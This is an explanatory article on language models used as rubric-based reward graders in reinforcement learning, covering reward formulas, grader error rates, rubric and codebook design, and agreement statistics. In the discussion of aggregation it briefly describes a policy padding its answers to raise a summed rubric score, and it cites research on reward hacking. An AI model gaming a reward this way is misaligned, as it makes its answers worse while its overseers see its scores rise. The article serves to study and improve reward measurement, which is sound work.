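# Reliability standards for language models used as rubric-based reward graders

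## How a written rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric-based reward grader is a language model that checks the responses of another model in training against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. Each requirement is called a criterion and usually has a weight for its importance. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the training software turns these verdicts into a number, the reward. The model that trains on this reward is called the policy. Developers use such graders for work that has no answer key, such as medical advice or research writing. The policy shifts toward whatever earns reward, whether or not the grader's verdicts are correct. If the grader misreads the same kind of answer thousands of times, the error changes how the policy writes.

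### From answer keys to rubrics

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, a procedure scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the procedure can be a short program that compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against test cases. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* points out that the property that makes these checks hard to cheat also limits them to tasks with clear, checkable outcomes.

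For everything else, the usual tool was a reward model, a network that learns to score responses by training on pairs that people have ranked. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models need many comparisons and overfit to superficial features such as length and formatting. They propose a separate checklist for each prompt instead. Written principles had already been used to guide AI feedback. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) start their history with Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applies one fixed set of principles to every prompt.

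In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the KMed team at the Korean company NAVER sorted its medical training data by the feedback available. Exam questions and diagnosis prediction have reference answers, so the model is rewarded when its answer matches. Consultations with patients and clinicians have no single correct reply, so the team had one model write a rubric for each of 10,000 conversations and another grade replies against it.

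Gunjal and colleagues also had a model write their rubrics, but showed it a reference answer first. They asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and got about 7.5 on average. One rubric concerns a man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). It gives weight 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and weight 2 to noting that the lab values indicate severe acidosis. A "pitfall" criterion with weight −1 covers failure to mention the risks of correcting the acidity too fast.

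### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.6 °C and asks what to do. An invented rubric for this prompt has three criteria:

- The response tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby the same day (weight +5).
- The response asks about warning signs such as poor feeding (weight +3).
- The response suggests a dose of fever medicine to try first (weight −2).

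The medicine criterion describes something a good response avoids, so "met" is bad news there. The policy writes four responses to the prompt, and the grader returns twelve verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine verdicts like this:

R = [ Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria ] ÷ Σ |w| over all criteria

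Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A response earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and every negative criterion it avoids. Dividing by the total weight, 10 in this case, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The score then goes to the optimizer, most often GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, PPO, needs a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others written for the same prompt:

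A = (R − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

This quantity is the advantage, and it applies to every token in the response. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, though the size of each policy update is limited. In the example, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation, calculated with a divisor of four, is 0.292.

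| Response | Same-day doctor (+5) | Warning signs (+3) | Medicine first (−2) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | not met | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| 2 | met | not met | not met | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| 3 | met | not met | met | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| 4 | not met | not met | not met | 0.2 | −1.37 |

Response 4 only advises watching the baby and phoning the doctor if things get worse. If the grader mistakenly accepts this as advice to take the baby to a doctor the same day, the response's score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the group mean rises from 0.6 to 0.725, and the standard deviation falls to 0.179.

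| Response | Score after the error | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.34 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.34 | −1.26 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −1.37 | −0.14 |

All four advantages change, even though the grader's assessment changed for only one response. Response 2 is the worrying case because training now discourages it exactly as much as response 4, even though its own verdicts are all correct and it sends the baby to a doctor, which response 4 does not. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so mistaken credit for one response lowers the advantages of the others. An error that affects the whole group equally leaves the advantages unchanged. For example, if all four responses had failed a criterion and the grader had passed them all, every score would have changed by the same amount. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage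 is zero and the prompt provides no training signal to the policy.

Papers handle negative criteria differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts the penalties, divides by the positive weights alone, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively in training ("avoids misinformation"), so there are no negative weights. GRPO cancels any constant shift or rescaling within a group, so the four responses above keep the same advantages under the subtracting formula. With clipping, however, a response that recommends the medicine and earns no positive points scores 0, the same as a response that is merely useless, so the penalty has no effect.

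Real groups are larger, so one wrong verdict affects them less. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 for each of 64 prompts at every step, with 5 to 10 criteria per rubric. That comes to more than 10,000 criterion scores per step, too many to check by hand. Their grader could also award part of a criterion's weight, which separates mediocre responses that a met-or-not verdict would give the same score.

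### A verdict on each criterion, or one overall mark

In the loop above, the grader judges each criterion and a formula adds up the results, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark, so the model weighs the criteria itself. Explicit aggregation can still put several criteria into one call to the grader. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares graders that see one criterion at a time with graders that see the full rubric at once, and both kinds are explicit because they return a verdict on every criterion.

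*Rubrics as Rewards* tested both forms of aggregation with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The researchers set the weights for explicit aggregation by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. For implicit aggregation, the grader gave a rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall. It produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with a policy trained on 1-to-10 ratings from a grader that had no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret and control but sometimes brittle. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained policies on HealthBench, so a bias in that model could have raised both the reward and the test result.

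A later experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also favors the implicit form. A small policy's score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0 after explicit training on medical prompts. Training with a holistic score over the same training criteria recovered nearly 40% of the loss. A sum rewards every extra item a response includes, so the policy can raise its score by padding unless some criterion penalizes it.

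The explicit form still has theoretical support. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) considers a grader that compares two responses and gives one overall preference. With K equally weighted criteria, the information that preference carries about any single criterion shrinks roughly as 1/K², because the other criteria obscure its effect. With ten criteria, it is about a hundredth of what it would be with one. Bhattarai and colleagues add that independent errors on separate criteria partly cancel in the sum, although errors that the criteria share do not.

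Explicit aggregation also makes a grader easier to audit, because it leaves a record of verdicts that a doctor can confirm or overturn one at a time. A single rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't show which criterion the grader got wrong.

### Counting the grader's errors

Each verdict, set against the truth, falls into one of four cells.

| | Criterion truly met | Criterion truly unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks it met | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
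| Grader marks it not met | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The mistake about the feverish baby was a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of truly unmet criteria that the grader marks met, or FP ÷ (FP + TN). The false negative rate is the share of truly met criteria that it marks not met, or FN ÷ (FN + TP). When a criterion has a negative weight, the consequences swap, so a false positive takes away points the response deserved.

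A grader's reported error rates depend on the denominator used. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate graders with the majority vote of three stronger ones. For GPT-4o-mini on science prompts, they report 75.8% agreement, 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all verdicts, although the researchers call them rates. If half the criteria were unmet, the false positive rate, measured as a share of unmet criteria, would be about 40%.

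Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when one outcome is rare, because a grader can score well by always giving the common verdict. Papers often report balanced accuracy or macro F1 instead. Balanced accuracy averages the share of met criteria that the grader marks met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks not met. Macro F1 averages the F1 score for "met", 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), and the F1 score for "not met", which uses TN in place of TP.

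They can disagree about which grader is better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain a violation. A violation counts as a "positive", much as it does for a negative criterion in a rubric.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
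| Grader B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues prefer grader A because balanced accuracy does not depend on how common violations are in the test set, while accuracy and macro F1 do. They set aside chance-corrected agreement measures such as Cohen's kappa, which compare one rater with another. The same argument applies to training, where a policy meets more criteria as it improves. Accuracy and macro F1 could then change from week to week even if the grader's two error rates stayed the same. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a test of graders on 2,458 human-labelled instances, also reports balanced accuracy because its classes are uneven.

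Balanced accuracy also affects how much a criterion of a given weight counts in the reward. Youden's J is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's weight in the expected reward is multiplied by the gap between the grader's average score on responses that satisfy the criterion and its average score on responses that don't. For met-or-not verdicts, that gap equals J. A criterion with weight 5, a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10% has a J of 0.6, so it counts in the expected reward like a perfectly graded criterion of weight 3.

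Rescaling each criterion to undo this can make the grader's rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues rescaled one grader's continuous scores using the true labels, the share of response groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. This happened partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

All these measures depend on the rubric's criteria being sound. A response to the worried parent could meet both positive criteria, avoid the negative one, and still put the advice to see a doctor after two pages of thermometer tips. The reward would then be wrong even though the grader judged every criterion correctly. To find grader errors, Mahmoud and colleagues have stronger graders apply the same rubric to the same responses. To find gaps in the rubric, they compare those graders' preferences with those of strong models that see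 no rubric. Judging a reward grader therefore requires checking both whether it applies the rubric consistently and correctly and whether the rubric captures what makes a response good.

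## Writing criteria that different graders apply the same way

Social scientists worked on applying criteria consistently long before language models existed. In content analysis, they turn newspaper articles, speeches or interviews into data by having coders sort them into categories. Coders work from a codebook, which defines each category and gives the rules for assigning text to it. This is nearly the same job as grading with a rubric. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, explains that agreement between coders matters because unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analyzing.

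### What goes into a codebook

Writing a criterion starts with deciding what its concept means. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that define a protest. ACLED, a project that records political violence, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent protests. A crowd that smashes shop windows can therefore count as a protest for the Consortium but not for ACLED. Neither project is wrong, because each needs a definition that suits its research.

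Rubric criteria can be ambiguous in the same way. One criterion in the feverish baby example was that the response "asks about warning signs such as poor feeding". If a response lists signs to watch for but doesn't ask about any, the criterion can be read either way.

Graders also need to know which text to judge and which surrounding text they may consult when deciding, a distinction that *Content Analysis* (Krippendorff, 2004) makes for coders. For example, some policies write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user never sees a warning that appears only in the reasoning. Two graders can apply the same criterion faithfully and still disagree if only one reads the reasoning.

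The categories should be exhaustive, so that every text fits at least one, and mutually exclusive, so that no text fits more than one. *The content analysis guidebook* (Neuendorf, 2017) lists both as standard requirements. Berg's textbook chapter *Content Analysis* adds that researchers must set the rules before the analysis begins and apply them so consistently that other people would get the same results from the same messages. Training methods that revise the rubric while the policy is learning deliberately break the requirement to set the rules in advance.

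Each category then gets a full entry. In 1998 MacQueen and colleagues proposed a format that many research teams still use: a short definition, a longer one, guidance on when to use the category and when not to, and examples. Halterman and Keith (2024) adapted a similar layout for language models in *Codebook LLMs*. One of their entries, from a dataset on violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent. Neither group can be a state force. A mob beating up police officers who have raided a gambling den therefore counts as a "violent political demonstration", not a riot. The entry includes this case as an example because few people would guess that from the word "riot".

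### One criterion rewritten as two entries

Suppose a user has taken ibuprofen for back pain every day for three weeks and asks whether to keep taking it. The rubric includes the criterion "Mentions side effects and advises seeing a doctor," with a weight of 6. This criterion contains two requirements, so the first step is to separate them. The entries below are invented, and a clinician might set some of the boundaries differently.

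| | Names a side effect (+3) | Sends the user to a doctor (+3) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The response names a recognized harm of regular ibuprofen use. | The response tells the user to consult a doctor about the pain or the ibuprofen. |
| Text to grade | The final answer only | The final answer only |
| Met if | It names stomach irritation, ulcers, bleeding, kidney damage, high blood pressure, heart attack or stroke, in technical or everyday words. | The advice applies to this user now. |
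| Not met if | It only says that medicines have side effects, or names only harms missing from the list. | The advice depends on a later event, mentions only another kind of professional, or is a general disclaimer. |
| Typical case | "Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers." | "See your doctor before you take any more." |
| Borderline, met | "Take it with food, as it can upset your stomach." | "It's worth having your doctor look at this." |
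| Borderline, not met | "Take it with food." | "See a doctor if it's no better in a month." |

Graders using the original sentence could reasonably split on every response in the next table.

| Response | Side effect | Doctor | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three weeks of this can give you an ulcer. Try a heat pack instead." | met | not met | Separate verdicts for the two requirements |
| "All medicines have side effects. See your doctor this week." | not met | met | The response must name a harm |
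| "It can harm your kidneys. See a doctor if the pain gets worse." | met | not met | Advice must apply now |
| "It can raise your blood pressure, so have a word with a pharmacist." | met | not met | Only a doctor counts |
| "Ibuprofen is addictive. Ask your doctor how to come off it." | not met | met | The harm must be on the list |
| "It can irritate the stomach. This is not medical advice; consult a professional." | met | not met | Disclaimers do not count |

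The original wording doesn't specify whether a pharmacist is good enough. In many places a pharmacist would be a sensible person to ask, so a rubric author could write the opposite rule. Either rule will make graders agree more often, but their agreement can't show whether the rule is medically right.

Splitting the criterion also changes the reward. The response that warns about ulcers but doesn't mention a doctor used to earn 0 or 6 points, depending on the grader, and now earns 3. If the author wanted to give credit only when both pieces of advice appear, it is better to keep one criterion and add "both must be present".

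### Training, piloting and a test on fresh material

People who write a codebook rarely foresee every disputed case, so they test it. In *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) reviewed 153 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They piloted their codebook in four rounds, each with ten randomly chosen papers. In each round, they applied the draft independently, then met to merge codes, add new ones and resolve disagreements.

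The team tracked progress with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The final values for the four parts of the codebook ranged from 0.773 to 0.887. The highest was for the limitations that papers acknowledged, but that score drops to 0.633 when the team calculates it over the initial 29 detailed codes, because fine distinctions are harder to agree on than broad ones.

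The classic procedure ends with a test in which coders who did not write the codebook apply it to texts not used in the pilot. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* calls agreement that extends to such outsiders external reliability, and agreement within the team internal reliability. The CHI figures measure internal reliability, since the researchers who coded the papers had all helped develop the codebook. People who have argued over a category for weeks share an understanding that they may never have written down. New texts matter too, because coders can remember how they settled the old ones.

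If the model that wrote a rubric also grades with it, repeated gradings may agree because it fills gaps in the wording the same way it did when writing. A grader from another developer would be a better test of what the text conveys by itself.

### How developers write reward rubrics

Reward rubrics are usually written without most of these steps. A model reads the prompt, and sometimes a reference answer as in Gunjal and colleagues' work, and writes all the criteria at once. No one tests whether separate graders applying the criteria to the same responses reach the same verdicts before training starts.

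The human pilot also exposes gaps in the definitions, because coders who are unsure ask questions, such as whether a labor strike counts as a protest, and the authors then have to decide. Halterman and Keith warn that language models instead "fail silently," returning a plausible label even when the category is poorly defined. In their simulations of an incomplete codebook, a more accurate model made the estimates less noisy but left them biased, because it applied the wrong definition more faithfully. By the same logic, a stronger grader would not fix the ibuprofen criterion, because it would still have to guess about the pharmacist.

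Experts can write rubrics more carefully, but this takes many hours. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 101 research prompts with 2,593 criteria. One expert drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed them and worked with the drafter until both approved, and a third made the final adjustments. The project took more than 2,800 hours, roughly 28 per prompt. At that rate, writing rubrics for the 10,000 medical conversations in the KMed project would take about 140 working years. Even this process, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, relies on experts reading each other's wording rather than on independent trial gradings.

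Criteria that a model writes without such care can make a grader less accurate. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the usual faults as criteria that overlap, mix separate qualities, miss important ones or even favor the worse response. On 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a test in which the grader must pick the better of two, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone.

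Showing the rubric writer eight sample responses raised accuracy to 66.8%. Shen and colleagues then split any criterion that more than two of the eight samples satisfied, and dropped duplicates and criteria that scored a weaker model's output above a stronger one's. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and accuracy reached 73.3% with weights that discount overlapping criteria. On a larger set of human preferences, rubrics written with sample responses still did slightly worse than no rubric (64.7% against 67.1%), and only the refined rubrics did better (73.7%).

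Of these methods, this one is closest to a pilot because it tries each criterion on real responses before using it. But it selects criteria that distinguish between responses, and graders can still interpret such a criterion in two ways. For example, "Advises seeing a doctor" would separate the ibuprofen responses very well but leave unclear whether advice to see a pharmacist counts.

### Where the comparison with codebooks breaks down

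A social scientist writes one codebook and applies it to thousands of texts, so months of preparation can be worthwhile. Preparing CAMEO, one of the four protest codebooks, took three to six people about six months. A reward rubric often serves a single prompt, and a training run may use it to grade only a few dozen responses. Writing two full entries by hand for every compound criterion in 10,000 rubrics is not feasible.

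Some rules in the ibuprofen entries, such as "a general disclaimer does not count as advice" and "grade the final answer only", would apply to nearly every medical prompt. Developers could write these rules once, pilot them properly and give them to the grader with every rubric. The rubric writer would then only need to decide what is specific to the prompt, such as the list of harms.

Mutual exclusivity also works differently. The Pakistani codebook assigns each event to one category, so "riot" and "violent political demonstration" must not overlap. A rubric is more like a questionnaire, with a separate question for each criterion. The two possible verdicts on a criterion must exclude each other, but a response can meet every criterion. Overlap between criteria leads to double counting. If the ibuprofen rubric also had a criterion for warning about stomach bleeding, one sentence would earn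 points twice. Graders might agree perfectly on both verdicts, so an agreement test would not reveal the problem.

Training human coders has no exact equivalent for model graders. People can discuss a hard case and remember what they decided, but a grader normally starts each call with the same weights and prompt, so the decision affects later grading only if someone adds it to the prompt or trains the model further. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) treats a particular combination of model version, prompt and sampling settings as one coder. On that view, a developer who updates the grader or rewords its instructions has a new coder and needs to repeat the reliability test.

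Further training can work well where the categories stay the same. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 21,000 hand-coded reports from Pakistan. The model's weighted F1, which averages F1 scores across categories and gives common ones more weight, rose from 0.53 to 0.82. A criterion that belongs to a single prompt has no comparable set of past decisions to learn from.

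### Checking that the grader uses the definition

A well-written entry doesn't help if the grader ignores it and relies on the words' usual meanings. Halterman and Keith tested for this in several ways. In one test, they added a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the document. A model passes only if it rejects the category when both the rule and the elephant sentence are present, and gives the normal answer when either or both are missing. In other tests, they replaced the category names with labels such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names so that each one headed another category's definition.

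Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on the elephant test and got worse when category names were uninformative or swapped. When the prompt contained only each category's name and definition, deleting the definition improved Mistral's results. Mistral also classified a passage about education funding as welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. A clearer layout still helped the models. Reorganizing the US protest codebook into labeled parts raised Mistral's weighted F1 from 0.51 to 0.65.

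These were small models from 2024, and the best current graders are far more capable, but the method is still useful because it is easy to repeat. For the ibuprofen rubric, a developer could reverse the pharmacist rule and grade the pharmacist response again, and the verdict should change from "not met" to "met". If it doesn't, the grader is applying a standard of adequate advice other than the rubric's, and more careful wording will not help much.

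Newer models can also get the direction of a criterion wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. They gave graders an invented response containing only follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, without explanation. This is a single artificial case, but it is a good reason to include an example of each verdict in the entry for any criterion about something a response should avoid.

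### Which changes in wording help

ResearchRubrics is one of the most direct tests. Nine experts graded 303 reports from three commercial research systems, and Sharma and colleagues measured how well model graders matched the experts' verdicts. The table shows macro F1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the grader that agreed best with the experts overall.

| System that wrote the reports | Three levels, original criteria | Two levels, original criteria | Two levels, examples removed | Two levels, criteria expanded by a model |
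|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.559 | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.567 | 0.760 | 0.733 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.557 | 0.721 | 0.709 | 0.528 |

The three levels were satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. Sharma and colleagues produced the two-level verdicts after the grading by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Agreement looks much better on two levels, but merging erases every disagreement between the merged levels, and macro F1 no longer includes a score for the difficult middle category. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. The comparison shows that people and models draw the boundaries of "partially" in different places, but not that a grader asked for a yes or no would judge better. Splitting a criterion that has two requirements gives partial credit without a middle level.

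The original criteria often contained short examples in brackets. When the researchers removed the examples, agreement fell by one to three points. The drop was modest, but it occurred for all three systems and for three-level grading too.

The expanded criteria did far worse, with losses of 19 to 22 points. The instructions for the expansion required definitions, examples and clear boundaries, as in a detailed codebook entry, but they also required the model to add any missing information and fit everything into one sentence of about 100 words. The model had no information about which boundaries the experts had in mind. If the experts graded against the shorter originals, as seems likely, a grader that faithfully applied an added requirement would have disagreed with them. The result is a good reason not to let a model invent the rules, but it provides little evidence about codebook entries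 whose rules come from the people who supply the verdicts.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested other rubric changes with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as graders. They used Kendall's tau to measure the models' agreement with people. It compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match completely. One dataset, InfoBench, breaks an instruction into yes-or-no questions about the response, much like a rubric.

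Asking each question in a separate call greatly improved agreement with the experts there. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 when it answered all the questions together, and Llama's figures were almost the same. In the combined calls, both models strongly tended to answer "yes". The gap was smaller for student essays, and combined calls sometimes did better. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's scores for content matched people's scores better in a combined call (0.652) than in a separate one (0.610).

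Huynh and colleagues also added three scored examples and some background to the separate calls. For GPT-4o, this raised agreement on all 13 essay criteria, in one case from 0.452 to 0.554. For Llama, it significantly lowered agreement on three criteria and raised it on two. On InfoBench, it made little difference for either model. The researchers note that the essay examples answered the same writing task and used the same scoring guide, while the InfoBench examples came from other instructions with other questions. Reward rubrics are like InfoBench in this respect, since their criteria change with every prompt. A fixed set of graded examples may therefore make little difference, and a borderline case written for the specific criterion seems a better use of the space.

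Agreement with people was also higher on the InfoBench responses that the three experts had scored identically. When experts disagree, rewording the grader's instructions can bring the grader closer to only some of them.

Han and Kim tried to automate the pilot. Five graders from three companies applied each rubric to a set of trial items. Claude Opus 5.5 was then shown the disputed items and the graders' reasons, and rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. For a set of news summaries, agreement between the graders (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. When the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses, alpha was 0.572, so the graders' disagreements had identified the unclear wording.

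The graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (Kendall's tau moved by −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of chat dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement, although only 5 of the 34 HealthBench criteria were rewritten. The editor could detect that a clause had two readings but not which one the human experts used, so it could make all the graders agree on the wrong one. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between graders to find unclear clauses, then using a few human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. Their nearly 130,000 evaluation calls took about a day and cost $237, so developers can afford to pilot a rubric with several graders, as long as someone who knows what each criterion is for resolves the disagreements.

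## Measuring agreement, and how consistent graders are

Before measuring whether a rubric produces consistent verdicts, developers have to decide what to compare a grader's verdicts with. Krippendorff names three possibilities. Stability is agreement between a coder's first and later verdicts on the same texts. Reproducibility is agreement between coders who apply the same codebook independently. Accuracy is agreement with verdicts that the researchers accept as correct. Krippendorff ranks stability as the weakest evidence and accuracy as the strongest, because a coder can repeat a mistake and several coders can make the same one.

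A grader using the ibuprofen rubric might give no credit for advice to see a pharmacist. The grader is stable if it does this every time, and the verdict is reproducible if graders from two other companies do the same. But all three graders are wrong if the clinician who wrote the criterion meant pharmacists to count.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is very common. Two graders that each pass 90% of responses at random will both pass 81% of them and both fail 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance.

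Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of model graders with human ones, gives the usual formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Pe equals the product of the two graders' shares of "met" verdicts plus the product of their shares of "not met" verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

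Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do ÷ De

For verdicts of "met" or "not met", Do is the share of same-item verdict pairs that differ. De is the share expected to differ if the same verdicts were assigned to the items at random. If two graders give n verdicts in total, m of them "met", then De = 2m(n − m) ÷ [n(n − 1)].

Alpha works with any number of graders and allows for missing verdicts. On a five-point scale, it can also treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) used it in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* to measure agreement among three experts who sorted research agents' failures into categories.

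Kappa calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, whereas alpha uses the pass rate across all verdicts. This matters when one grader is more lenient. If graders A and B both pass the same 40 of 100 responses, both fail another 20, and disagree on the remaining 40, all of which A passes, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17. Kappa is higher because graders with different pass rates would agree less often by chance than two graders who both had the pooled rate.

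The next table shows two invented sets of 100 verdicts with identical percent agreement.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both graders fail | 45 | 5 |
| Only grader A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only grader B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |

In the balanced set, each grader passes 50 responses, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each grader passes 90. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

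### Is the low figure an artifact or a warning?

Graders can agree often and still have a low kappa. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990, and statisticians have argued about it since at least then. Some consider the low kappa an artifact of one category being rare, while others think it correctly shows that the graders agree on little besides the easy, common verdict.

Both views have some merit. Suppose a grader has a fixed error rate of 5%, both on criteria that are truly met and on those that are truly unmet, and the developer tests it on three sets of material.

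| Criteria truly met | Accuracy | Kappa | Youden's J | "Not met" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 68% |
| 98% | 95% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 28% |

The grader is equally good at telling met from unmet criteria in every row, so kappa falls only because the mix of met and unmet criteria changes. This is why Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, which carries the same information as J. But in the bottom row, almost three-quarters of the grader's "not met" verdicts are wrong, which the 95% accuracy does not show.

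Both situations occur in real data. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models grade GPT-4o mini's responses on six yes-or-no criteria. The models graded 300 responses to requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 to requests about violence, self-harm and crime. The table gives the agreement between the graders on the English responses.

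| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is safe | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is helpful | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Gives warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is culturally sensitive | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

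The "helpful" row closely matches the invented example. Agreement is 90% on both sets of responses, but alpha is 0.19 on the advice responses and 0.78 on the violence ones. These values imply that chance alone would produce about 88% agreement on the advice responses and about 55% on the violence ones.

The artifact explanation is convincing for refusals of advice requests, because GPT-4o mini almost never refused them. Six graders form 15 pairs, so 300 responses give 4,500 pairs of verdicts, and only about ten of those pairs disagreed. The alpha of 0.40 therefore depends on a few responses and could be very different in another sample.

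The figure for the safety of advice is a real cause for concern. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most responses as unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, and the other graders mostly disagreed. The criterion covers only whether the response is safe, so its definition seems to have a gap that a codebook pilot should catch.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues interpret high percent agreement with a low alpha in two ways. When they describe their method, they warn that a dominant label can lower alpha even when graders usually match, so they recommend reporting percent agreement. In their discussion, they treat high percent agreement with an alpha near zero as inflated agreement without meaningful reliability. They conclude that researchers should report both figures.

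Reporting how many cases receive the rare verdict, and how often graders agree on them, would usually show which reading applies. In the lopsided set above, grader A fails ten responses and grader B also fails five of those. Agreement on "pass" is 94%, but agreement on "fail" is only 50%. Agreement on "pass" is calculated as twice the number of responses that both graders passed, divided by the sum of the two graders' passes.

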